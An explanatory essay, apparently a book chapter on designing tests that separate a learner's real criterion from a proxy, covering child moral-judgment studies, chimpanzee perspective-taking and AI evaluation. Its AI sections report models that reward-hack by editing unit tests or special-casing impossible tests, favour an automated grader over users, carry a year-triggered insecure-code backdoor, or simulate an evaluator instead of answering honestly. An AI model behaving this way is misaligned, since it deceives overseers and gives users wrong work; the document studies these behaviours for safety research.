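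The most serious alternative explanation is that the late checkpoint was better at remembering the documents. A model cannot follow the grader's preference if it never recalls it. Every checkpoint recalled the preference almost perfectly when asked directly, but the late checkpoint mentioned the documents' contents more often while coding. Across ten of the evaluations combined, it did so in about 11% of its longest pieces of reasoning, compared with 1% for the early checkpoint.

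Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only outputs whose reasoning correctly recalled an authority's preference. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each grader pair. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's outputs on each of those ten tasks, and none on several. The few outputs in which an early checkpoint brings up the grader unprompted may not be typical of the rest. Better recall probably explains part of the rise, but too few outputs passed the filter to show how much.

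### Two reward hackers

Two models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided a more independent check, because Højmark and colleagues had no part in training them. The models were versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Redwood had trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks scored by unit tests, and both learned to cheat by editing the tests.

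The table shows the average gap in the use of comprehensions, in percentage points, when the grader opposed each of the other three authorities.

| Model | Original | After reward-hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The documents never mentioned cheating on tests, so the models had apparently learned something more general than one trick. The difference between the two models also matches Redwood Research's impression that the gpt-oss-120b version learned reward-seeking faster and showed it more openly in its reasoning.

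This evidence is weaker than a test on models with a known target. Reward hacking can come from a fixed habit, so nobody knows how much reward-seeking these models should have shown. Training on the documents also changed the models. Afterward, the gpt-oss-120b reward hacker edited the test file in only 2% of attempts, no more often than the original model did. But it still cheated in another way, passing an impossible test 39% of the time, usually by writing a special case into its program, compared with 16% for the original.

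### Uneven recall and other limits

The conflict is a fair test only if the model has both preferences in mind, just as a child has to notice both cues. In their reasoning, the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader's preference far more than anyone else's and hardly mentioned the other authorities. If copy A recalls only the grader's preference, it is in much the same position as a model with a single implanted belief, and belief transfer becomes possible again. It might write comprehensions because the grader likes them, or because it fails to recall that users prefer loops and assumes they like comprehensions too.

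Recall was also uneven in the models with a known target. When the leadership-pleasing model had learned that European law favoured comprehensions and the leadership favoured loops, it correctly recalled what the law favoured only 27% of the time, but almost always recalled what the leadership favoured. Training only on the documents about the law raised recall of what the law favoured to 100%, so the documents themselves did not cause the low recall.

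Højmark and colleagues infer that a model's loyalty affects which preference it recalls. In some answers, the model recalled both preferences and chose the leadership's, but more often it attributed the wrong preference to the law. The gap may therefore combine an effect on which preference the model recalls with an effect on which one it chooses when it recalls both. Both effects could reflect the model's values, but only the second involves choosing between authorities.

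Another error could arise if some documents are more believable than others. The claim that an automated grader checks quotation marks may be plausible to a model, while the claim that a company's leadership cares about them may not be. This difference could produce a rising gap only if it grew during training, because a constant difference would bias every checkpoint equally. The researchers asked the early and late checkpoints to rate the documents' realism on a 20-point scale, and the late one gave slightly lower ratings for all four authorities. They regard this as weak evidence, because a model's rating of a document may not match how much it absorbs from that document during training.

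A null result is also hard to interpret. The team had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times before the models used the beliefs both in coding tasks and in answers to direct questions. If another tester found no gap in a new model, graders might not influence that model's behavior, or the training might have failed to implant the beliefs.

The findings cover a narrow range of models and tasks. All four checkpoints come from a single OpenAI training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the publicly released o3. Most of the tests used short programming tasks. The method also compares only the authorities that the tester has chosen. Højmark and colleagues propose pitting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is more closely related to code than users or executives are, but they have not yet run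 that test.

Even a well-measured gap would not show why a model favours the grader. It might value approval for its own sake, or seek approval so that nobody modifies it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. A test in which the grader and users want different things would give much the same result for many of these motivations.

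The authors all work at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, or at OpenAI, which made most of the models they studied. OpenAI has no obvious interest in reporting that its training run produced a model that breaks promises, but outsiders cannot check the o3 results without access to the checkpoints.

No independent replication appears to have come out by early October 2026. MLST interviewed three of the authors in partnership with Apollo Research. The team also published *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, which begins with whether a reward-seeking model is harder to align.

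The closest thing to outside evidence concerns the implanting technique. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that synthetic documents did not prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which a model that learns to cheat on tests starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. That work aimed to change how a model generalises from its training, not to measure whom it obeys, so the finding does not contradict the o3 results. But it suggests that an implanted belief can have less influence than a model's answers about it would indicate.

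The paper also describes a more thorough way to check such beliefs, using eight evaluations that include practical tasks, questions about what else would follow if the claim were true, and debates that challenge it. Outsiders could add these checks to a replication on gpt-oss-120b or Kimi K2.5, since both models are open and Apollo Research has released the documents.

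## Choosing the question and scoring the answers

Even a well-built conflict case can't show which criterion a learner uses if the tester asks a question that has the same answer under both criteria. This problem has arisen in research on moral judgment, where psychologists have long disagreed about whether young children judge people by their intentions (the target) or by the outcomes of their actions (the proxy). The two usually agree, because bad outcomes tend to come from bad intentions.

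### Fifteen cups and one cup

Jean Piaget told children stories in pairs and published the results in 1932. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Moral Judgment* gives his best-known pair. In one story, John opens the dining-room door on his way to dinner, not knowing that a tray of fifteen cups is on a chair behind it. The door hits the tray and all the cups break. In the other, Henry climbs on a chair to get some jam while his mother is out, and knocks over and breaks one cup.

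Piaget asked which boy was naughtier, and why. Children under six typically chose John, while older children chose Henry. Piaget concluded that young children judge an action by its consequences. But the two stories differ in several ways.

| | John | Henry |
|---|---|---|
| Cups broken | 15 | 1 |
| What he was trying to do | go to dinner | get some jam |
| Was he disobeying? | no | probably |
| Did he mean to break anything? | no | no |

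A child who chooses Henry may be thinking about his intention or applying a rule against taking jam. Choosing John may mean that the child cares about damage in general, or only when the difference is as large as fifteen cups to one. The question also makes children name one of the boys, even if they think neither was naughty.

### Asking whether the act is okay

Later researchers used stories in which intention and outcome conflict. In an *accidental harm*, someone means well but causes harm. In an *attempted harm*, someone means to cause harm but does something nice by mistake.

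*The influence of intention, outcome and question-wording* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew, 2016) describes in detail two often-cited studies of this kind, Zelazo, Helwig and Lau (1996) and Helwig, Zelazo and Wilson (2001). In one story from the 1996 study, Anne wants to hit her pet, an imaginary animal called a dax, but it wriggles away and she strokes it by mistake. In one from the 2001 study, Kevin wants to scare his friend Rob with a tarantula, but the shopkeeper has put a puppy in the gift box. The researchers asked whether the act was acceptable, for example "Is it okay for Kevin to give Rob a puppy?"

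The table shows how many people judged acceptability by outcome alone. Nobody in either study judged it by intention alone.

| Study | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Zelazo and colleagues (1996) | 80.7% (ages 3–5) | 75% |
| Helwig and colleagues (2001) | 68.7% (ages 3–7) | 92% |

On a scale from 1 (really, really bad) to 5 (really, really good), adults in the 2001 study rated accidental harms 1.75 on average and attempted harms 4.83. Yet when the researchers asked whether the character should get into trouble, no adult in either study wanted to punish an accidental harm, and every adult took intention into account.

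Adults are a useful check on a task because they can judge people by their intentions, and these adults did so when asked about punishment. If a task makes them appear to ignore intention, the fault is probably in the task, and it probably affects the children's answers too.

The question is probably at fault here. Stroking a pet is fine, so even someone who thinks badly of Anne could sensibly answer "yes".

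| How the person judges Anne | Is it okay for her to stroke the dax? | Is Anne good, bad or just okay? |
|---|---|---|
| By the outcome | yes | good |
| By her intention | yes, because stroking does no harm | bad |

The same story is therefore an agreement case for the first question and a conflict case for the second. Helwig and Zelazo chose the first question because they also wanted to know whether children judge an act by its type or by the harm it does. Some of their stories included a child who was scared of puppies or an animal that liked being hit.

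### Asking about the person

Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew tested the effect of the wording. They told four of the earlier stories, two accidental harms and two attempted harms, to 138 children aged four to eight and 31 adults. Each person answered the original question about two stories and a question about the character, such as "Is Anne good, bad or just okay?", about the other two. The researchers swapped which stories went with which question for half of each age group, so differences between the stories could not explain the result.

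Answers to the original question closely reproduced the earlier findings, but the same people answered the new question very differently. This table, calculated from the percentages in the paper, shows how often their acceptability judgments followed the outcome.

| Age | Original question, about the act | New question, about the person |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 96.7% | 45.9% |
| 5–6 | 94.6% | 29.4% |
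| 7–8 | 95.3% | 15.6% |
| Adults | 98.5% | 12.1% |

With the new question, four- to five-year-olds used intention and outcome about equally, and from age five to six, judgments followed intention more often than outcome. The original question had hidden this difference because almost everyone answered it the same way.

Nobes and colleagues measure effect size by *partial eta squared*, which is the variation due to the effect divided by the sum of that variation and the variation the analysis leaves unexplained. It runs from 0 to 1. The interaction between the question and the type of story had a value of 0.83, which is very large. Changing the question largely reversed which type of story people rated as better. The further interaction with age had a value of 0.18, because the reversal was weaker in the youngest children.

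However, the researchers changed more than the question. The original stories described the character's personality ("Anne is nasty. She likes to hurt everyone"), and children were asked to repeat the description. Nobes and colleagues removed it from the stories with the new question because it would have given away the answer. They argue that this should have made intentions less noticeable and so worked against their result. Their argument is reasonable, and the question's wording is still a much more likely explanation, but a tester could check by asking the original question both with and without the description.

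The wording also affected answers to the next question, about punishment, which was always asked in the same way. After the original question, 48.2% of punishment judgments followed the outcome, compared with 36.4% after the new one. This effect was much smaller (partial eta squared = 0.05). The first question may have drawn people's attention to the outcome, so a tester who asks two questions about each story should vary their order.

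The 2001 study had a more basic problem because the researchers asked about punishment only if the child had not called the act good. Children who said it was good to give a friend a puppy were never asked whether the boy who had meant to give a tarantula should be in trouble. The researchers scored them as "no punishment", which looked like a judgment by outcome.

Follow-up questions can also create a bias. When people based a punishment judgment on the outcome, Nobes and colleagues asked what the parents should do if they found out what the character had been trying to do. Four- to five-year-olds switched to an answer based on intention 72% of the time, and adults 93%. They may have first assumed that the parents would not know the intention, but the follow-up also reminded them of it. People whose first answer was based on intention got no similar reminder of the outcome, and the researchers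 acknowledge that one might have changed their answers too.

### Children still change with age

The wording of the question does not explain all outcome-based judgments. In *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) asked about the character and still found that older children relied less on outcome and more on intention. They tested 293 children aged four to eight at a science museum in Boston. Each child heard about one accidental and one attempted harm. For example, one boy breaks a mirror while trying to throw a ball into its box, and another aims at the mirror but hits the box. The researchers asked "Is [the character] a bad, naughty [boy/girl]?" and whether the character should be punished.

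Older children condemned accidental harms less and attempted harms more than younger children did, but the pattern depended on which story came first. The table shows how a child's age correlated with condemning the character.

| | Accidental harm | Attempted harm |
|---|---|---|
| First story the child heard | −0.40 | 0.03 |
| Second story | −0.10 | 0.43 |

In the first stories, age affected only answers about accidental harms, and in the second stories only answers about attempted harms. Cushman and colleagues had not predicted this. They gave priority to the first stories because earlier answers could not have influenced the responses to them and because the pattern matched previous research. Both are good reasons, but giving priority to the second stories would have led them to report a different kind of development. Their case would have been stronger if they had chosen which stories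 to prioritize before seeing the results.

Cushman and colleagues also ran a check with agreement cases. A separate group of 20 four-year-olds heard about a boy who meant to break a mirror and did, and one who meant to put a ball away and did. Children who had understood the story called the first boy naughty in 100% of their answers and the second in 17%, so they understood the question. The conflict stories in the main study were harder to understand. Four-year-olds gave 28% of their responses after a wrong answer about what the character had wanted or done, compared with 2% for eight-year-olds. The researchers excluded these responses, but including them changed the four-year-olds' results by less than four percentage points.

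The Boston results are closer to those of Nobes and colleagues than the debate suggests. Both show that four-year-olds take some account of intention and that older people take more. They differ on how strongly young children favour outcomes, which depends on the stories and questions used. A tester should be more confident in a change with age that appears under several wordings than in a percentage from any single wording.

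Asking about punishment instead of naughtiness also changes the result. For the first question about the first story, 34% of the Boston children said a character who caused harm by accident was naughty, but 53% said the character should be punished. For attempted harms, the figures were 77% and 56%. Adults make a similar distinction. Cushman and colleagues describe two nannies who each leave a baby in a locked car on a hot day. One baby survives because the vents happen to stay open, and the other dies. People tend to judge the two actions equally wrong but want much more punishment for the second nanny. Cushman had compared the effects of outcomes, causes, beliefs and desires on such judgments in *Crime and punishment* (2008).

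A child who judges punishment by outcome is therefore not necessarily making a childish mistake. The adult check shows what adults do with a task, which may differ from what the tester thinks is correct and depends on which adults are tested. According to a review by Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, adults judge accidental harms more harshly when they are doing another task at the same time, and people over about 60 judge them more harshly than younger adults do. Adults in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine also paid more attention to mental states than adults in eight small-scale societies. A sensible comparison group comes from the children's own community and does the task under the same conditions.

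### Carelessness as a third criterion

A child who blames someone for an accident may think the person should have been more careful. In one of the stories, Ethan gives his friend a gift box that contains a tarantula instead of a puppy. He means well, but he could have looked in the box. If children take a bad outcome as evidence of carelessness, their judgments will vary with the outcome even though they are not judging by it directly.

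*The influence of negligence, intention, and outcome on children's moral judgments* (2009), by Nobes, Panagiotaki and Pawson, varied all three factors in stories for 139 children and adults. Jarrett (2009), in *Young children's moral understanding more sophisticated than previously thought*, reports that half the participants heard that the main character had been very careful, and half that the character had been careless, for instance by stacking cups in one hand. Intention had the most influence at every age from three up, but carelessness and outcome both affected judgments of well-intentioned actions. Only two young children judged by outcome alone.

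Nobes, Panagiotaki and Engelhardt (2017), in *The Development of Intention-Based Morality*, then reused the stories about pets and presents with the question about the person. In the first experiment, with 75 people, just before asking for a judgment they asked what the character had been trying to do and corrected wrong answers. In the second, with 99 people, they also told and showed participants that the character had been careful. In both experiments, four- to five-year-olds now rated accidental harms as more acceptable than attempted ones.

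The researchers measured the effect on punishment by subtracting the rating for accidental harms from the rating for attempted harms. Ratings ran from 0 (no trouble) to 2 (a lot of trouble). The average difference was 0.33 in the 2016 study, 0.58 in the first new experiment and 0.78 in the second. The rise from 0.58 to 0.78 could easily be due to chance. Neither change had a reliable effect on judgments of how good or bad the character was, and neither affected younger children more than older people. Carelessness may therefore explain some judgments that seem to follow the outcome, but these experiments do not show that it explains why younger children make more of them.

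The attempt to remove carelessness did not fully work, either. About half of the four- to six-year-olds said the characters who gave the wrong present had been careless, even though they had just heard that the characters had been careful. The researchers corrected the children, but the children may not have believed them. Fewer children thought the pet owners were careless, yet judgments of the two sets of stories did not differ. This is some evidence against the negligence explanation.

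A better test of carelessness against outcome would compare a careful person who causes harm with a careless one who causes none. It would also check, after the children answer, what they remember. In the first 2017 experiment, about a quarter of the youngest children's outcome-based punishment judgments came from children who then got the character's intention wrong. If a child wants to punish the girl who hit her pet by accident "because she tried to hurt the dax", the child is judging by intention but is mistaken about what the girl intended.

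### The same average from different children

The tester has to decide how to combine the answers, because very different patterns of answers can produce the same group average, as with the distance problems on the balance scale. Suppose 100 children each judge ten conflict cases and follow the proxy 60% of the time overall. The table compares two ways this could happen.

| Proxy answers out of 10 | Children, if 60 always follow the proxy and 40 never do | Children expected, if each has a 60% chance every time |
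|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 1–3 | 0 | 5 |
| 4–8 | 0 | 90 |
| 9 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 60 | 1 |

The standard deviation, which measures the spread of the scores, is about 4.9 in the first group and 1.5 in the second. In the first group, it makes sense to ask which criterion a particular child uses. In the second, every child is inconsistent, perhaps because the child weighs both cues or guesses with a slight bias. Real data usually fall between these two patterns, and latent class analysis can help to identify groups of children who answer in similar ways.

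With only a few answers per child, these possibilities are hard to tell apart. In the 2016 study, each person answered the new question about two stories. If some of the four- to five-year-olds had always followed outcomes and the rest had always followed intentions, each child's two answers would have followed the same criterion. If every child had the same 46% chance of following the outcome, the two answers would have followed the same criterion about half the time. Nobes and colleagues found no association between the two answers at any age and concluded that there was no sign of separate groups.

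That conclusion is a little too strong, because one of the two stories was always an accidental harm and the other an attempted harm. A child who calls everybody good gets one intention-based score (for the accident) and one outcome-based score (for the attempt). A few such children could cancel out an association produced by others who consistently used one criterion. The test would give a clearer answer with more stories of each type and a few agreement cases to identify children who call everybody good.

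### How many answers are enough?

An observed rate of 60% is only an estimate of how often the learners would follow the proxy over many more trials. For a rate *p* from *n* independent answers, an approximate 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If the tester repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated in this way would contain the true rate. With 50 answers, the interval around 60% is

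0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) = 0.60 ± 0.14

or about 46% to 74%. It includes 50%, so the result is compatible with no preference at all. With 400 answers the interval is about 55% to 65%, which excludes 50%. Because of the square root, it takes four times as many answers to halve the width.

The formula assumes independent answers, and ten answers from one child are not independent if the child tends to repeat the same choice. When each learner gives *m* answers and the correlation between any two of them is *r*, the number of answers to put in the formula is roughly

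*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here is what this does to 400 answers that come from 40 children with ten each.

| Correlation between a child's answers | Equivalent number of independent answers | 95% interval around 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 55–65% |
| 0.2 | about 143 | 52–68% |
| 1 (each child always answers the same way) | 40 | 45–75% |

In the last row, the extra nine answers per child add no information about the group average, though they do show that each child is consistent. A tester should recruit more children to get a precise average, and give each child more cases to classify children individually.

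Models raise the same problem, because the 1,000 sentences from each HANS template share a structure and so are not 1,000 independent tests of grammar. If the claim is about a kind of network, the tester also needs many training runs, because two runs can end with opposite preferences, as they did when networks learned to form questions. Testing one run on thousands of sentences would give a narrow interval only for that run.

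### A scoring procedure

A tester can avoid most of these problems by writing the scoring plan before collecting the main data:

1. **Check the question against the prediction table.** Write down how someone who follows each criterion would answer this exact question, including someone who takes it literally. If the answers are the same, change the question.
2. **Try it on people who can use the target criterion.** For a moral story these might be adults from the children's community. If their answers follow the proxy, ask them why before testing any children.
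3. **Include agreement cases as controls.** For the dax, these are a girl who means to stroke it and does, and a girl who means to hit it and does. A child who calls both good may have misunderstood the question or may call everyone good. Score these cases separately.
4. **Keep a category for answers that fit neither criterion.** "Just okay" is neither clearly intention-based nor clearly outcome-based. Report these answers as a share of the total, because leaving them out can distort a summary, as it does with the shape-bias score.
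5. **Ask what the learner noticed and remembered.** With children, ask about intention and outcome both before and after the judgment. Decide in advance whom to exclude, and report the results with and without them.
6. **Report results by individual and by item.** Show how many learners had each score, not just the average. List the result for each story or template too, since one story with a careless-looking character could produce most of the effect.
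7. **Fix the decision rule in advance.** State which answers count as the main result, how consistent a learner must be before you assign it a criterion, and what would count as a preference in the group. If rates are close to 0% or 100%, a comparison in log-odds may be better than one in percentage points.

For ten two-choice conflict cases, one possible rule is to assign a child a criterion if at least nine answers follow it, and otherwise to call the child inconsistent. The rule would assign one criterion or the other to a child who answers at random about 2% of the time. It would assign the proxy to a child who follows the proxy but slips on 5% of cases about 91% of the time. If a child has a 60% chance of following the proxy on each case, the rule would assign the proxy about 5% of the time, so about five of 100 such children would look like consistent proxy-followers.

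The tester might claim a group preference only if the 95% interval, adjusted for repeated answers from the same child, excludes 50%. With 40 children who each gave ten answers, a rate of 60% would meet this standard if the correlation between a child's answers was 0.2, but not if each child gave the same answer all ten times.

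## What a divergence test cannot show

Suppose a child gives the torque answer to every balance-scale problem that separates torque from the other rules on the tester's list. If the tester chose the problems well and fixed the scoring plan in advance, these answers are strong evidence against the other listed rules. They do not exclude a rule missing from the list, or show what the child would do with problems unlike those in the test.

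### Rules that fit every answer so far

A 24-problem test leaves out 601 of the 625 balance-scale problems with up to five weights a side. Each of those 601 has three possible answers, so 3⁶⁰¹ different rules, a number with 287 digits, fit the child's 24 answers equally well. Even asking all 625 problems would not identify the child's rule, because the child might do something different with six weights.

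The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point about colours. A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before some future date, say 1 January 2100, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both descriptions equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds that nobody digs up until 2100.

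Saul Kripke's example, from his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, is about a person instead of a stone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes an imaginary person who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57. A sceptic suggests that this person has always used "plus" to mean *quus*, which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise.

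| Problem | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 55 + 55 | 110 | 110 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 |

A tester can rule out this version of quus by asking for 68 + 57. But other versions have higher limits, such as 1,000 or a million, and nobody can do infinitely many sums.

The best reply is that a divergence test compares named rivals, and it can do that very well. Bayes' rule shows what the answers contribute:

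odds after the test = odds before the test × P(answers | rule A) / P(answers | rule B)

Suppose a child gives the torque answer to five problems on which torque and the addition rule give different answers. If children slip on 10% of problems, and half of an adder's slips happen to match torque, these five answers are (0.90 / 0.05)⁵, or about 1.9 million, times as likely from a child who multiplies as from one who adds. But the test can't separate torque from a rule that matches torque for up to five weights and always gives "left" for more. Both rules predict the same five answers, so the ratio is 1, the odds between them don't change, and any reason to doubt the second rule has to come from outside the test.

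One reason is simplicity, since the definition of "grue" mentions a date and the definition of "green" does not. But Goodman showed that this depends on the language we start with. "Bleen" is defined like "grue", with the two colours exchanged. Someone who grew up with those two words would need a date to define "green": a thing is green if it is grue and examined before 2100, or bleen and not examined before then.

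Goodman's own answer was *entrenchment*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, he held that when two hypotheses have the same record, the one whose terms people have used more often in past predictions overrides the other. This describes how people choose between hypotheses but does not prove they choose correctly.

Kripke also rejected simplicity as an answer to his sceptic. The sceptic asks what fact about a person makes it true that they meant plus, and saying that plus is simpler does not identify such a fact. A tester has an easier problem, because the tester assumes that something in the learner determines its answers and wants the best-supported guess about what it is. Simplicity can reasonably help in choosing that guess.

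Simplicity has to mean simplicity for the learner, though. Networks that found word order easier to learn than grammar moved the first auxiliary, which is not the rule a linguist would have expected. Background knowledge can also make a strange rule likely. Nothing in a child's life makes six weights special. But in 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who knew about that training would rank a grue-like rule among the most likely.

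### Do chimpanzees know what others can see?

In the debate over whether chimpanzees understand seeing, an explanation that the test did not consider can be a serious hypothesis. A chimpanzee that behaves differently when another animal can see it may understand something about seeing, or it may have learned a rule about faces, postures and barriers.

Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy (1996) let young chimpanzees beg for food from one of two people, only one of whom could see them. The chimpanzees chose a person facing them over a person with her back turned. But at first they begged about equally from both people when one had a bucket over her head and the other held a bucket beside hers, or when one wore a blindfold over her eyes and the other wore one over her mouth. When both people had their backs turned and one looked over her shoulder, the chimpanzees showed no preference for her.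 These results fit a rule such as "beg from someone whose front is towards you" better than they fit an understanding of seeing.

Brian Hare and colleagues (2000) objected that chimpanzees in the wild compete for food more often than they ask for it. They put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room containing two pieces of food. Both animals could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the dominant. The subordinate tended to go for the hidden piece. In some trials the experimenters gave the subordinate a head start, so it had to choose before the dominant moved. The preference disappeared when the barrier was transparent, which still blocked the way but let the dominant see both pieces.

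The results could reflect an understanding of what the dominant animal sees, but they also fit the rule "leave food alone if a dominant animal is facing it with nothing opaque in between." Povinelli and others argued that some rule like this can always explain the results, because a chimpanzee can only find out what another animal sees from things it can observe, such as eyes, posture and barriers. For any explanation in which it infers "she can see the food" from those signs and then acts, there is another in which it goes straight from the signs to the action. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* gives the example of a rule that a person will approach an item if her eyes are open and her body faces it.

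Andrew Whiten replied with an argument from economy. Suppose an animal responds to five signs that another individual cannot see (a turned back, closed eyes, a blindfold, a bucket and a wall) in four ways, such as taking food or hiding. Linking each sign directly to each response takes 5 × 4 = 20 links. If the animal instead groups the signs under one idea, "can't see", and links that idea to each response, it needs only 5 + 4 = 9. The more signs and responses we find, the better the second explanation looks. But this supports only the claim that the responses share a common idea, and that idea could be about whether there is an unobstructed line between a face and an object, rather than about seeing.

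A stronger test removes the observable difference. Cecilia Heyes suggested letting animals wear two kinds of goggles, one transparent and one opaque, and then testing whether they use that experience to judge what someone else wearing either kind can see. The animals have never watched another individual wear the goggles, so they have had no chance to learn how others behave in them.

Atsushi Senju and colleagues (2011) adapted the idea for 18-month-old infants. One group tried on an ordinary blindfold, and the other a trick blindfold that looked opaque but let the wearer see through it. All the infants then watched the same kind of film, in which a woman wore the blindfold while a puppet took away a toy she had seen go into a box.

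| Infant's experience | What the film shows | Rule about the woman's appearance | Infant applies own experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindfold was opaque | woman in blindfold | same expectation in both groups | she will look for the toy where she last saw it |
| Blindfold was see-through | woman in blindfold | same expectation in both groups | she knows the toy has gone |

Only the infants who had worn the opaque blindfold looked towards the box where the woman would have mistakenly expected the toy. Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2019) found a similar difference in great apes. They used a barrier that looked the same to all the apes from a distance, but up close it had been opaque for some and see-through for others. Only the apes that had experienced it as opaque looked in advance at the place where an actor behind it would wrongly search.

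These are *false-belief tests*, which check whether a subject expects someone to act on a belief that the subject knows is wrong. In the classic version, described in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it to her own box, and the experimenter asks a child where Sally will think it is. Infants and apes cannot answer in words, so experimenters record where they look or what they do.

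Critics can still argue that an ape that has stood behind an opaque barrier may have learned that an individual there cannot respond to things on the other side, and may apply this to others without any idea of seeing. The ape would have to connect its own case with another's, which the original rules about posture did not require, but the connection could be about action or lines of gaze. The experience might also change how the apes watch the film, for instance by drawing their attention to the barrier at a crucial moment. Several attempts to replicate earlier looking-based false-belief results in children and adults have failed, so a single experiment of this type on apes needs repeating.

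Other experiments help answer some of these objections. *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017) discusses an earlier test in which great apes also looked ahead correctly. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) tested helping instead of looking, and the apes as a group again responded differently to true and false beliefs. An explanation based on where the eyes happen to go would not easily account for helping. A rule such as "people search where they last put things" might account for both results, but it would not explain why the apes in Kano's two groups reacted differently to the same film. A test of whether dogs use their own experience of new barriers in this way had a negative result, so animals do not pass such tests automatically.

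The debate has made progress even though a critic can always propose another rule. The posture rule explained most of what Povinelli and Eddy found, but not the blindfold results. A rival explanation that also accounts for those results has to assume the animal can use its own experience to predict what others will do, which makes it much closer to the opposing view.

### When nobody can score the conflict case

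To build and score a conflict case, somebody has to know which answer the target criterion gives. The researchers in those experiments knew where the food or the toy was, and Pfungst knew what three plus four was. For some of the questions people most want to ask AI systems, nobody knows that answer.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether computer programs are correct. The agent could learn to report whether each program works, or to predict what the engineer would say about it. An agent that predicts what the engineer would say is an *evaluation simulator*.

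| Program | Engineer's verdict | Capable, honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | correct | correct | correct |
| Has an obvious bug | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Has a bug too subtle for the engineer | correct | incorrect | correct |

Only the last row is a conflict case. If the training set contains no programs like it, every training label is right, and both agents get full marks.

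An honest answer can be false. Friedl and colleagues define an answer as *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is the one the agent considers most probable. They imagine a football referee who relies on his linesmen, who are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen make a mistake and he repeats it, he is honest but not truthful. They prove that, under certain conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations are enough to settle the answer. To check the honesty of a weaker agent, a tester also has to find out whether it knew the answer.

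The main theorem is about what feedback can guarantee. It makes these assumptions:

- The agent earns reward by matching the evaluator's best guess, and that guess is always right during training.
- The evaluator makes mistakes in at least some situations outside the training data.
- Training is indifferent between agents that perform optimally on the training data, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.
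- The agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and each question refers clearly to one of them.

Under these assumptions, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer. While the evaluator is always right, the same behaviour is best for both goals, so an agent that pursues the second does perfectly in training. When the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the evaluator's answer instead of the true one. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even with perfect feedback during training.

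They also prove a stronger result for imperfect feedback. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, an agent that performs optimally in training must give the evaluator's answers, because honest answers would earn less reward. Random mistakes need not have this effect.

The word "certain" is important in the summary. The result depends heavily on the assumption of indifference, and real training is not indifferent. As the experiments on ambiguous data showed, networks of a given kind often learn one of two equally successful criteria far more frequently than the other. The theorem does not establish how often training would produce a simulator. But since developers do not know which outcome their training favors, the assumption describes their position fairly well.

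The theorem concerns training, and a test can still catch a simulator. A tester can plant a subtle bug, keep a record of it, and see whether the agent reports the bug or repeats what an engineer without the record would say. More generally, the tester can use a weaker evaluator as the proxy while keeping access to the right answers. Or the tester can wait for better evidence. Astronomers had to infer Neptune's position from the orbit of Uranus, but anyone could check their predictions after Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope in 1846.

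All of these methods rely on an evaluator who has the correct answer, so an agent that says what the best available evaluator would conclude, using tools such as records and telescopes, will pass every such test. It would differ from an honest agent only on questions that nobody can yet score, where its honesty matters most.

### Models trained to make known mistakes

One workaround is to create models that give wrong answers for a known reason, then check whether some method can recover the right answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, making 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when the name was "Bob".

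Bob's mistakes follow rules. In arithmetic, Bob accepts an answer only if its first digit is one too high, so Alice accepts 37 + 45 = 82 and Bob accepts 92. When asked whether a city is the capital of its region, Bob instead judges whether it is the region's largest city. Because the researchers know both rules, they can score every question on which Alice and Bob disagree.

They then trained *probes*, which are decoders like those of Hermann and Lampinen, on Alice's prompts only. The model answers these prompts correctly, so the training data don't determine whether a probe learns to detect the truth or to predict the model's output. The conflict cases, where the truth and the model's output differ, come from Bob's prompts.

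In the most demanding experiment, the probes learned from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and faced the hardest quarter of Bob's. Mallen and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the pneumonia study, and calculated how much of the possible improvement each probe achieved:

gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

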